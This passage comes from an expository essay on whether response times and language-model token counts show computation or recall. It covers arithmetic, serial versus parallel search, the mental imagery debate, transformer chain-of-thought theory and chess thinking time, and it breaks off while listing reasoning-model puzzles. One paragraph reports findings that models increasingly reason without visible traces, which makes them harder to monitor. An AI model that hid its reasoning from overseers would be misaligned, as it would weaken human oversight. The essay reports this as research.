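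With age, problem size had less effect on response time but more effect on activity in the basal ganglia, the prefrontal cortex and part of the intraparietal sulcus, a fold towards the back of the brain. This happened only for sums in which neither number was larger than four, as automatic counting predicts. The main analysis left out ties and totals of ten, so the disputed tens can't account for the difference.

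The scans are better evidence for a boundary at four than for counting. A brain area that responds to the size of numbers might also respond to competition between similar sums. The study also compared different people at each age rather than following anyone's counting as it became automatic.

Children's response times give evidence for both counting and retrieval. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and Prado (2023) found negative slopes on some problems, meaning that children solved the larger ones faster than the smaller ones. They concluded that children start retrieving answers on the largest problems first, and explained this as a race between retrieval and a counting procedure, which counting can win. Logan's model has the same race, but its procedure never gets faster, so retrieval eventually wins. If counting does speed up with practice, it could stay faster than retrieval on sums that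 need only a few steps, while retrieval takes over on sums that need the most.

Andras and Macizo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (*Journal of Experimental Child Psychology*). Leaving out ties, the 12-year-olds, like the 6-year-olds, were slower on larger sums throughout the range of small additions, with no sign that the effect stopped when a number was larger than four. Andras and Macizo took this as evidence that children move from counting to retrieval. The result counts against a boundary at four, but response times would also rise across the whole range if some of the 12-year-olds were still counting deliberately on the larger sums.

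Careful timing of single-digit sums has not settled whether adults remember the answer to 3 + 2 or count to get it. Timing the same sums more precisely is unlikely to help much, because a fast count and a slow recall can differ by less than the time it takes to say the answer.

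## Why can different processes show the same cost profile?

More precise timing can't distinguish between two processes that produce the same response times. Psychologists found such a pair while studying Sternberg's digit-list experiment, where each extra digit added about 38 ms to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones one at a time, which is called serial processing. But parallel processing, in which all the comparisons start together and may finish at different times, can produce the same response times.

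Sternberg had good reason to reject the simplest kind of parallel search, because his response times rose in a straight line as the list grew. Suppose that each comparison takes 38 ms on average, however many others are under way, and that the times follow an exponential distribution. People can be sure that a digit is not on the list only when the slowest comparison has finished, and the slowest of many tends to be slower than the slowest of a few. The search would take 38 ms on average for one digit, 57 ms for two, 70 ms for three and 93 ms for six. Each extra digit would add less time than the one before, whereas a serial search would rise in a straight line to 228 ms for six digits.

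This argument assumes that the comparisons don't slow each other down. As the psychologist James Townsend recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), he and others showed around 1970 that a parallel search can also produce a straight line if the comparisons share a limited capacity. Let *v* be the total capacity, measured in comparisons completed per millisecond, and let *n* be the number of digits on the list. While *k* comparisons are unfinished, each gets an equal share, *v*/*k*. Suppose that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next instant depends only on its share. The combined rate at which the *k* comparisons finish is:

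*k* × *v*/*k* = *v*

The average wait for the next comparison to finish is therefore 1/*v*, whatever the value of *k*. When a comparison finishes, the remaining ones divide its share among them, so the next wait also averages 1/*v*. The whole search consists of *n* such waits, so it takes *n*/*v* on average.

A serial search that gives the full capacity to one digit at a time also takes 1/*v* per digit, or *n*/*v* in total. If *v* is one comparison per 38 ms, both searches take 114 ms on average for three digits. Under these assumptions, the distribution of response times is also the same, so data from individual trials wouldn't distinguish the two searches.

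A straight-line rise in response time with list length therefore shows that a person can do only so much at once, but not that they work in steps. The two explanations of the fan effect differ in the same way, since one-by-one search works in steps and shared activation divides a limited capacity. Townsend points out that a flat line is more informative. A serial search could produce one only if each comparison sped up by just enough to offset the longer list.

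Researchers can learn more by keeping the number of items fixed and making individual comparisons harder. Suppose each of two comparisons takes 200 ms when easy and 300 ms when hard. A serial search takes 400 ms if both are easy, 500 ms if one is hard and 600 ms if both are hard. A parallel search whose comparisons don't share capacity takes 200, 300 and 300 ms in the same three cases, because the two delays overlap. When times vary from trial to trial, the second delay adds some time, but less than the first. This test extends Sternberg's additive factors method to parallel processes.

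Even this test can fail to detect the shared-capacity search. If a hard comparison differs from an easy one only in needing more work, a fixed capacity that is never idle will finish the same total work in the same time, whatever the order, so the two delays add up as they do in a serial search.

Another test is to show people two targets when one would be enough to answer. White and colleagues (2026) found that a second target helped people detect the colour of written words, which rules out the standard serial model. When people had to judge the words' meaning, a second target made them worse. That result fits either a serial model or some limited-capacity parallel models, so the ambiguity Townsend described still arises.

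### The premises behind the inference

Inferring a process from its cost requires a measure that reflects the work and a cost profile that no rival process predicts. It also requires that the cost come from doing the work, rather than from what the solver knows or believes about how long the task should take.

Townsend's example challenges the assumption that no rival process could produce the same cost profile. In the simpler parallel search, where comparisons don't share capacity, six comparisons take only about two and a half times as long as one. Response time can therefore understate the work done, and a nearly flat profile may involve a good deal of computation. Researchers studying mental images long disputed whether costs come from the work itself.

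### Scanning a mental image

In the 1970s, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images work rather like pictures, so shifting attention farther across one should take longer. In *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978), Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball asked 11 students to memorise a map of a fictional island with seven locations, including a hut, a well and a lake. The students pictured the map and focused on one location. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. Across the 21 pairs of locations, the correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

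Kosslyn and colleagues tested whether longer distances take more time only because people pass more objects on the way. They used imagined rows of letters and varied the distance to a letter independently of the number of letters in between. Greater distance and more letters each increased response time. In another experiment, students learned the island map but only had to say, as quickly as possible, whether the second object was on it. The correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09, which suggested that distance matters only when people use the image.

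The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued, first in 1981 and more fully in *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002), that the times came from people's knowledge of the world. In his view, asking people to imagine scanning a map invites them to simulate looking at a real one. They know that looking across a greater distance takes longer, so they take longer to press the button. He called this tacit knowledge, because people can use it without being able to state it. Someone who imagines a performance of the Minute Waltz should take about a minute, but we can learn little from that time about how the mind stores music.

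Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map with lights at the target locations. Each light went off when the next came on. People then imagined the same map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In a second experiment, people focused on one location in their image and then gave its compass direction from a second location. They had to shift their focus to the second location to answer, but distance again had no effect.

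These experiments show that people can move around an image without scanning it, but scanning may still take time of its own when people do it. Similarly, an adult who counts on from the larger number will take longer over 4 + 5 than over 2 + 7, but might take equally long over both when told to recall the answers. Equal times under the new instructions wouldn't mean that the adult had only pretended to count before.

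One reply from Kosslyn's side was that when the experimenters explained the hypothesis to the students after the map experiment, none said they had suspected it. This is weak evidence because people may sense what an experimenter wants without being able or willing to say so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* explains. In 1983, Margaret Intons-Peterson led some research assistants to expect better performance with mental images and others to expect it with visible displays. Although all the assistants read from the same scripts, participants did better in whichever condition their assistant expected to go better. Videotapes showed that the assistants had read the instructions for that condition more slowly and clearly.

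Pierre Jolicoeur and Kosslyn noted that response times in Intons-Peterson's study rose with distance whatever the assistants expected. This suggests that people weren't slower over longer distances just to please the experimenter. It doesn't answer Pylyshyn's objection, since people can know how long it takes to look across a map without knowing what an experimenter hopes to find.

Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker didn't ask people to scan. Their participants judged whether an arrow pointed at the remembered position of a dot, and took longer when the dot was further away. Other people predicted this when asked, but didn't predict that the shortest distance would break the pattern by taking longer. Finke and Pinker argued that participants couldn't have been reproducing a pattern people didn't expect. Pylyshyn replied that the exception probably had a separate cause, such as crowded attention.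 If so, tacit knowledge could still explain the times at the other distances, but it wouldn't explain why people would simulate scanning without being asked.

Borst, Kosslyn and Denis (2006), in *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms*, gave people both the map type of task and the arrow type, using the same image of dots. Response times rose linearly with distance in both tasks, but the two slopes were not consistently related. Borst and colleagues concluded that different processes produced this linear pattern, with people mainly transforming the image in one task and mainly shifting their attention in the other.

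Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning in mental images with scanning in visible displays and concluded that people can process the two in the same way. Pylyshyn's account also predicts a close match, because a good simulation of looking should take about as long as looking. By then, the dispute had turned to other kinds of evidence. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) argued that tacit knowledge was at best an incomplete explanation and that settling the matter would require knowing about the brain. Kosslyn (2003) held that imagining a shape produces a pattern of activity in brain areas that are laid out like a map of the visual field. Pylyshyn answered that the activity doesn't preserve properties such as the size of the imagined object.

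### Exchanging pictures for descriptions

John Anderson, who had discovered the fan effect, argued that behaviour alone could not decide between the two sides. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978), he pointed out that a theory of imagery has two parts, the stored representation and the processes that operate on it. A change in one can make up for a change in the other.

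Suppose that one theory says people store a picture of the island, and its rival says they store a list of coordinates. Let *T* be a rule that turns any picture into a list, and *T*⁻¹ the rule that turns the list back into the same picture. For any operation *P* on pictures, such as rotating the island, the rival theory can include a matching operation on lists:

*P*′ = *T* · *P* · *T*⁻¹

A theory that says the mind stores lists can match one that says it stores pictures by including an operation equivalent to turning the list into a picture, rotating the picture, and turning the result back into a list. The two theories then predict the same answers. They can also predict the same response times if the list theorist is free to choose how long each operation on a list takes. For example, scanning could mean changing the coordinates by a small amount at a time, which would take longer for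 greater distances.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the conclusions Anderson drew from his theorem did not follow. Among other assumptions, he criticised the one that a reversible rule always connects the two representations. If people stored only the order of the places along a path, for example, they would lose the distances and could not rebuild the map. The objection limits the theorem to theories that store the same information. To choose between such theories, a researcher still needs some reason to prefer one set of processing times over another.

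### What would make two systems strongly equivalent?

Pylyshyn wanted to restrict the theorist's freedom to choose those times. In his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, he called two systems strongly equivalent if they not only give the same answers but also carry out the same algorithm using the same basic operations. A six-year-old who adds 4 + 5 by counting on from the larger number gets the same answer as a calculator, but only a solver that also counts on from the larger number could be strongly equivalent to the child.

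The basic operations belong to what Pylyshyn called the cognitive architecture, the part of the mind that stays the same when a person learns a new fact or adopts a new goal. If each operation takes a fixed amount of time or number of tokens, a problem that needs more operations will take longer or use more tokens. Two systems whose response times or token counts rise and fall together across many problems are then probably going through the same steps. But if beliefs or goals determine the time or token count, the match may show only that both systems have similar expectations about how long an answer should take.

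Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with a box that emits short and long pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain sequence of long and short pulses. An engineer could search the wiring without finding the cause, because the box is sending English words in Morse code. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "*i* before *e* except after *c*", and the same box would show a different pattern if it sent words from another language.

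Pylyshyn's test for such cases is to change what people believe about the task. If their response times change in a way that makes sense given the new belief, the pattern is cognitively penetrable and can't come from the architecture alone. A pattern that doesn't change doesn't necessarily come from the architecture of the process under study, because some beliefs are hard to change and the pattern might come from another system, such as vision.

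Tacit knowledge is a much less likely explanation for response times in mental addition. The students in Uittenhove and colleagues' study said they had remembered the smallest sums, so they had little apparent reason to imitate the delays of a counting process they didn't think they were using. Pylyshyn's objection is a greater concern for a language model that has learned in training how much to write on problems that look hard.

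### A machine that only looks things up

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation by retrieval alone. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and again prints the next one. Block argued that the machine has no intelligence of its own, however good its answers are, because the programmers did all the thinking.

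The machine's response times might reveal that it looks up its answers, since a hard question takes it no more work than an easy one. But the programmers could store a delay with each answer, copied from a person who had worked the answer out. The machine's cost profile would then match the person's exactly, although the delays would be read from the table rather than produced by solving the problem.

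No timing test could expose a table that stored the right delays, but the size of the table might rule it out. The computer scientist Hector Levesque made this argument with a simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (Levesque, 2009). There are 10^10 possibilities for each number, counting those that begin with zeros, so the number of different problems is:

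(10^10)^20 = 10^200

A table with an entry for each problem could not exist, because the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Ignoring the order of the numbers in each problem shrinks the table by a factor of at most 2.4 × 10^18, which still leaves more than 10^181 entries.

A person who can't add could instead follow a short book that explains how to add column by column and lists the 100 sums of two single digits. Levesque was arguing against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Searle held that the man still wouldn't understand Chinese even if he memorised the whole book. Levesque replied that someone who memorised the short addition book would have learned to add, and that only the impossibly large book would teach them nothing. Philosophers can dispute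 whether the same is true of Chinese, but anyone who follows the addition book is computing, because they carry out intermediate steps.

Larger tables reduce the number of steps but don't eliminate them all. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have 10^20 entries. A person could use it to add twenty such numbers by treating each as a single large digit, but would still need 19 additions and have to keep track of what to carry.

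The storage argument works only if the tester chooses problems at random from the full range, after the solver's memory is fixed. If the tester always uses the same thousand problems, a table of a thousand answers is enough. The argument doesn't require the solver to be very accurate, because a table that covered only one problem in a million would still need 10^194 entries.

There are only 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, so anyone could remember them all, and storage limits can't show whether adults retrieve or compute the answer to 3 + 2. For blocks problems, what storage limits rule out depends on the number of blocks and the solver's memory. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, which gives 169 pairs of a starting arrangement and a goal. Eight blocks can stand in 394,353 arrangements, which gives more than 155 billion pairs. No person could memorise a plan for each pair, but a large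 computer could store them all. A solver with less memory could use one plan for all the problems that differ only in the names of the blocks, but it would then have to do the matching that Nebel and Koehler studied.

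## What does a token count measure?

A language model makes one pass through the same layers for every token it generates. Pylyshyn's test of strong equivalence needs basic operations that take the same amount of processing whatever the solver believes, and this pass is the closest thing to one in a reasoning model. Training can change how many tokens a model writes, but not how many layers it uses for each one.

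Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every vector, partly through attention, which mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. The last token's vector in the top layer determines the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the number of layers as a constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the text.

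Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so a model with *L* layers can carry out at most *L* dependent steps in one pass. A longer problem gives it more vectors to update at once, but no more layers. To go further, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the bottom layer, where another *L* steps can begin. A trace of *T* tokens takes *T* passes, and the first token of the answer takes one more, so the longest possible chain of dependent steps is:

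*L* × (*T* + 1)

A model with 60 layers can take 60 sequential steps if it answers immediately, and 60,060 if it writes 1,000 tokens first. Results can return to the first layer only through a written token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The model can also use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but a result from layer 40 is available only to layer 41 and above.

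The token count therefore measures how many passes the model makes one after another. It is a poorer measure of total arithmetic, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones, so the 10,000th attends to ten times as many as the 1,000th. It also gives every token the same weight, even if the model settles on some of them in its early layers. Layer-by-layer measures of effort are designed to detect when this happens.

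### What do intermediate tokens make possible?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer with ideal settings could solve if it wrote different amounts of intermediate text. Their results describe how the length of that text has to grow with the length of the problem, *n*, ignoring constant factors.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
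|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log *n* | Slightly more at most, and still not reachability |
| In proportion to *n* | Any problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| In proportion to *n*² | Reachability |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, like a turnstile that is locked or unlocked, and each symbol it reads can move it to another state. Reachability means deciding whether you can get from one point in a network to another by following one-way links. The amount of writing differs greatly between rows of the table. For a problem of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about ten and *n*² is a million.

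The claims about what transformers cannot do depend on widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, and the claims about what they can do assume a slightly modified transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that a transformer can track a series of rearrangements of five objects if it generates a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the problem. Most theorists think a fixed-depth circuit cannot do this for series of every length.

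A model can still solve a small problem in one pass. Sixty layers are enough to track a turnstile's state through a few pushes, and a short enough problem has so few versions that the model could store all the answers.

### How many tokens does a problem need?

The parity problem is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. For the string 1 0 1 1 0, a trace could give the parity after each bit: odd, odd, even, odd, odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit, so a single pass can produce it easily. A string of *N* bits then takes *N* tokens.

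Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that no trace can be shorter than this by more than a constant factor. Their proof applies to a simplified transformer with hard attention. Attention heads select what a layer reads, and under hard attention each head can read only one position at a time.

The proof begins by fixing some of the bits so that the heads attend mainly to those, and each vector depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Suppose that 10,000 bits are still free, and that fixing 50 more determines any one token of the trace. Fixing 5,000 bits then determines a whole trace of 100 tokens, including the answer, and leaves 5,000 bits free. Flipping one of those free bits changes the correct answer, but the model still writes the same trace and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong about one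 of the two strings. The argument no longer applies once the trace has about 200 tokens, or twice as many for a string twice as long.

Amiri and colleagues proved similar bounds for multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list and deciding reachability. They also trained transformers on parity problems of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when the trace gave the running parity at least once every three bits or so, which is consistent with a minimum trace length that grows with the string.

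However, parity also shows how much such a bound depends on the simplified model. Real transformers can attend to many positions at once, so in principle they can count all the 1s in parallel without a trace. In practice, training seldom finds this solution for long strings, because flipping any single bit changes the answer and the model's settings would have to be extremely precise. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for learning parity that is much more favourable with intermediate steps than without them. A transformer may therefore need a trace for parity only because the parallel solution is hard to learn.

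Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, started from a different limit, on how much information can move through the model while it generates one token. Wherever the text is split, only a fixed number of bits and a fixed number of individual tokens can cross from the first part to the second. Parity is easy under this limit because a single bit can summarise the first part, but deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is hard because the model must pass on the difference between the two counts, which can be large.

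Tomlinson and colleagues proved that this majority problem needs a trace at least proportional to the length of the string. They proved the same kind of bound for two other problems. One is reachability, where the trace must grow at least in proportion to the number of links. The other is a matching problem, in which the solver looks for two numbers in a list that, when added to the last number, give a multiple of a given number.

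A longer problem doesn't always need a longer trace. Suppose a list gives the next place to visit from each of 100 places. Starting from the first place and making five moves takes five tokens, one for each place reached, and would still take five if the list covered 1,000 places. The structural variable here is the number of moves, not the amount of text the model has to read.

Tomlinson and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the three hard problems, with 500 examples at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. Without reasoning, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning, it was close to perfect, and the token count rose roughly linearly with problem size. On some problems that the theory counts as easy, such as finding the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect without reasoning. When it did reason about those, it used no more tokens for long lists than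 for short ones, so the rise on the hard problems was not just due to longer prompts.

Models can write far more than they need to. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000–9,000 tokens on the largest matching and majority problems, yet got only about three-quarters of the larger majority problems right. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's own reasoning and asked it to reason in its answer, 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the largest matching and reachability problems. With limits of 50 or 100 words, it regained only part of the accuracy it had lost when its own reasoning was switched off.

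### Short traces are more informative than long ones

If a trace is shorter than a problem is known to require, the model cannot have used a general step-by-step method. The proofs establish how fast the required number of tokens grows in the hardest cases, not a minimum for a particular model and string, so a researcher has to look at a range of problem sizes. If the token count stays flat as problems get larger and accuracy stays high, the model must have recalled the answers or used a shortcut that happened to work on the test problems. If the token count stays flat and accuracy falls, the model was probably guessing.

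A long trace doesn't show that the model computed anything, since the extra text may only have helped it recall an answer. To infer computation, a researcher also needs to know that the answers are right and that the model could not have got them any other way.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, studied a problem that comes close to meeting this standard. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the solver has to work out its final orientation after a series of rotations, whose order matters. If each rotation is chosen from 60, there are 60^16 (about 2.8 × 10^28) possible series of 16 rotations, so Levesque's storage argument rules out a table of answers. Theory also indicates that, for long series, a solver limited to a fixed number of passes can do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

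He and colleagues trained small transformers to write down the orientation after every rotation. The models answered every problem correctly, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished trace with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is what guessing would give. Models trained to write down only some of the orientations never did better than guessing. A model that solves new problems of this kind must therefore be computing the answer through its trace. This conclusion rests on the model's accuracy, though, and a model that wrote twice as much to get the same answers would not necessarily have computed more.

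The same test is harder to interpret on ordinary mathematics. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, replacing the trace with filler reduced the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. This shows that the models needed their traces, but not whether they needed them for computation or recall.

Shuffling the sentences of a trace, by contrast, reduced accuracy by at most 4.5 points. The order could still have been essential while the model was writing, because the researchers shuffled each trace only after the model had finished it. By then, the trace usually contained the answer, and the model only had to find the right sentence.

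### How much can a model do in one pass?

A model can take several steps of a procedure in a single pass, so a token count of zero doesn't mean that it did no work. He and colleagues measured this by training transformers to solve the rotation problem without writing a trace. Transformers with two layers could follow about eight rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

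These models followed more rotations than they had layers. This is compatible with the limit of *L* dependent steps because a model can combine rotations in parallel. It can combine the first with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the two results. Handling eight rotations this way takes three rounds instead of seven steps in a row, and a layer may be able to combine more than two at once. The obvious procedure for a task can therefore have many more steps than the task requires in sequence.

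A flat token count is weak evidence of retrieval when the problems are small. A model might work out every problem up to a certain size in one pass and need extra tokens only for larger ones. Its token count would then be flat up to that size and rise after it, even though the model computed every answer.

Larger models don't necessarily manage more steps on an unfamiliar task. He and colleagues described the rotation problem in words to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have many more layers than the small transformers. With a full trace, the largest model was right 62% of the time for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without a trace, no model was right more than 3% of the time, even for four rotations.

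Four rotations should not be too many for a model of this depth. The Qwen3 models also did as badly on two versions of the problem that a single pass can handle in principle, so they had probably never learned to do this kind of task without writing out the steps. On MATH-500, the four models in the other experiment solved 13–33% of the problems without their traces, and the largest model solved the most. The number of steps a model can take without writing depends on the task as well as the model.

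Models also seem to be doing a growing share of their work without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which fits OpenAI's finding that this ability grows with better initial training. If a newer model writes fewer tokens on the same problems, it may be retrieving more of the answers from memory or doing more computation in each pass, and we can't tell which from the token count.

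### Tokens without content and reasoning without tokens

In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that a transformer can do better on some problems when its trace contains only a repeated filler token, such as a dot. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash does better on factual questions after a repeated "Let me think", and many recent models solve more mathematics problems when filler precedes a forced answer.

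Filler helps because each dot gives the model another vector to update in every layer. But the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. The longest chain of dependent steps still has length *L*, however many dots there are.

The extra vectors help with work that can be done in parallel. To decide whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a solver might have to check 161,700 combinations, but no check depends on another. Filler helps little when each step needs the result of the one before. Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer using only dots to compute a string's parity would need a trace that grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length, whereas a trace of running parities grows only in proportion to the length.

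A trace can therefore contain tokens that add parallel work without lengthening the chain of steps. A reader can recognise a row of dots as filler, but ordinary sentences might serve the same purpose. If a model writes a paragraph of pleasantries before it answers, the token count includes that paragraph whether or not the model used the extra vectors.

Some newer designs have the opposite problem: they take further steps without writing anything. One approach feeds the model's final vector back in as input in place of a token. Another runs the same block of layers repeatedly before each token. If a model runs a block of ten layers 20 times, it can take 200 dependent steps per token. Running the block 40 times would double that without changing the token count, so a researcher would have to count the repetitions as well. He and colleagues point out that the theoretical limits still apply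 if the number of repetitions is fixed, but not if it grows with the problem.

Models can also be trained to leave out their traces and answer directly. There are then no hidden repetitions to count, because the model uses a single pass and can solve only problems that *L* layers can compute.

### Different tokenizers give different counts

The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, also affects the count. One tokenizer might treat 1024 as a single token, while another splits it into four digits. With the second tokenizer, a model that kept a running total would use up to four times as many tokens for the same calculation. Similarly, Tomlinson and colleagues found that, in theory, their method for the majority problem takes a number of tokens proportional to *n* log *n* if the model has to write its counts in binary, but proportional to *n* if each count fits into one token.

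A tokenizer that made every trace longer by the same proportion would change the slope of the cost profile but not its shape or its correlation with response times. But a tokenizer that splits numbers into digits lengthens only the traces that contain long numbers. With such a tokenizer, adding 4,821 to 3,977 takes more tokens than adding 8 to 7, even if the model only restates each problem and retrieves the answer. A researcher could mistake the difference for a problem-size effect. To avoid this, researchers need easy and hard problems that are about equally long when written out and have intermediate results of about equal length.

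## Does cost rise with the depth of search?

Search depth is the number of moves a solver must look ahead to find a solution. If every position offers three moves, there are 81 possible sequences of four moves and 243 of five, so each extra move triples the work of checking them all. Good solvers skip most sequences, but a search should still take more time or tokens when the solution is further ahead.

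### Thinking time in chess

Chess websites record how long people think before each move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games. In each position, the chess program Stockfish chose a move twice, first looking only one move ahead and then searching to a depth of 15, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit of computation was the difference in value between the two choices:

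benefit = *U*(deep choice) − *U*(shallow choice)

Here *U* is the player's chance of winning after the move, according to the deeper search. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero. In one example with a large benefit, the shallow search chose to capture a pawn with the queen, but the deeper search found that this would let White force checkmate.

Players thought longer when the benefit was greater, whatever the time limit. As the benefit went from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move rose by about 6.7 seconds in games that gave each player ten minutes and by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, though the difference was modest.

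A deeper search isn't always more useful. Looking two moves ahead may be enough to avoid losing the game, while a much longer calculation may only confirm the move that looked best at first. The study therefore shows that people think longer when it helps most, but not how much time each extra move of depth adds.

Players also can't know the benefit of thinking beforehand, so they have to estimate it. Russek and colleagues calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their true values are uncertain. This expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did, and higher values predicted longer thinking even in positions where the actual benefit was zero. Thinking time in chess therefore depends partly on how much thought seems worthwhile in a position, which is close to Pylyshyn's concern about image scanning.

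### Planning a route through a maze

A simpler task makes depth easier to measure. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, asked 94 people to find a hidden reward in a small online maze. Each time they reached it, the task moved them to a random square and they had to find their way back. They had 20 seconds to reach the reward as many times as they could.

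To isolate thinking time, the researchers used a more elaborate version of Donders's subtraction. In separate rounds, they showed people the best path, so that people only had to see it and respond. They used those times to estimate how much of each ordinary response time was spent thinking. People thought longer when they were further from the reward, and longest before the first move of each route. This suggests that they worked out most of the route at the start and then followed it from memory. The researchers timed each move separately, so the extra thinking time on longer routes wasn't simply the time needed to carry out more moves.

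Jensen and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the task. At each step it could either move, which took 400 ms of the 20 seconds, or simulate a route of up to eight moves, called a rollout, which took 120 ms whatever its length. Training rewarded the network for reaching the goal and left it to learn when a rollout was worth the time. It came to use more rollouts far from the goal and at the start of a route, where people also thought longest. Because every rollout took the same time, the network could think longer only by running more of them.

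The network matched people only weakly on individual moves. Its probability of a rollout had a correlation of 0.186 with human thinking time, lower than the 0.272 for distance to the goal alone. When Jensen and colleagues controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070.

Researchers can test whether the network's rollouts help it. When they stopped the results of the rollouts from reaching the rest of the network, extra rollouts helped much less. When they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing, the network collected fewer rewards. The network was therefore using the extra time for useful computation, which is harder to establish for people.

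### Do chess experts search or recognise?

Chess players may not need to search at all if they recognise the position. According to an influential theory from the 1970s, experts have stored many familiar groups of pieces, along with the moves that usually suit them. Critics of the theory argue that experts also look further ahead than other players. Both sides have used speed chess as evidence, because recognition is fast and search is slow.

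Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied tournaments in which players had five minutes for a whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Their results in these games accounted for up to 81% of the variance in their ordinary ratings. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that the top grandmaster Garry Kasparov played only slightly worse when he faced about half a dozen strong opponents at once and had little time to think about each game.

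Kasparov's performance rating fell from 2750 to 2646, and critics disputed that this drop was slight. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, pointed out that losing about 100 points would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth at the time, and to around 60th by the time they wrote. They also found that ratings predicted results less well as time limits tightened, both online and in world championship matches. If strong players relied mainly on recognition, time pressure should have hurt them less than their opponents, and ratings should have predicted results at least as well as before.

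The high correlation Burns found is also compatible with search, because players who recognise positions well may also search well, and they can look ahead a little even in a few seconds.

*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared 20 grandmasters in slow games and speed games against the same opponents. The average error per move rose from 0.20 to 0.38, where 1 is roughly the value of a pawn, when the average time per move fell from three minutes to 7.5 seconds. The paper also examined seven world champions in title matches. Moves that took less than a minute usually had smaller errors than slower ones, presumably because the players moved quickly in easy positions. But errors on fast moves rose sharply just before move 40, when players were running out of time.

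A fast move can come from good recognition, from a lack of time to search, or, as Vidulich and Tsang note, from a long search during the opponent's turn. The player's clock doesn't include that search, just as a token count doesn't include computation the model doesn't write out.

Experts probably use both recall and search, depending on the position. In a laboratory study that Vidulich and Tsang describe, stronger players kept the first move they had thought of in 73% of easy positions, but in only 22% of difficult ones. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* reports that Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet found that stronger players searched deeper in very complex positions. Some measures of search were ten times higher than in earlier studies, which had often used simpler positions. Testing people only on easy problems can therefore make it look as if they rely on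 recall alone, even if they are able to search.

### Token counts that rise and then fall

Researchers who study reasoning models usually make a puzzle harder by making it bigger. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave four puzzles to early reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
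- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
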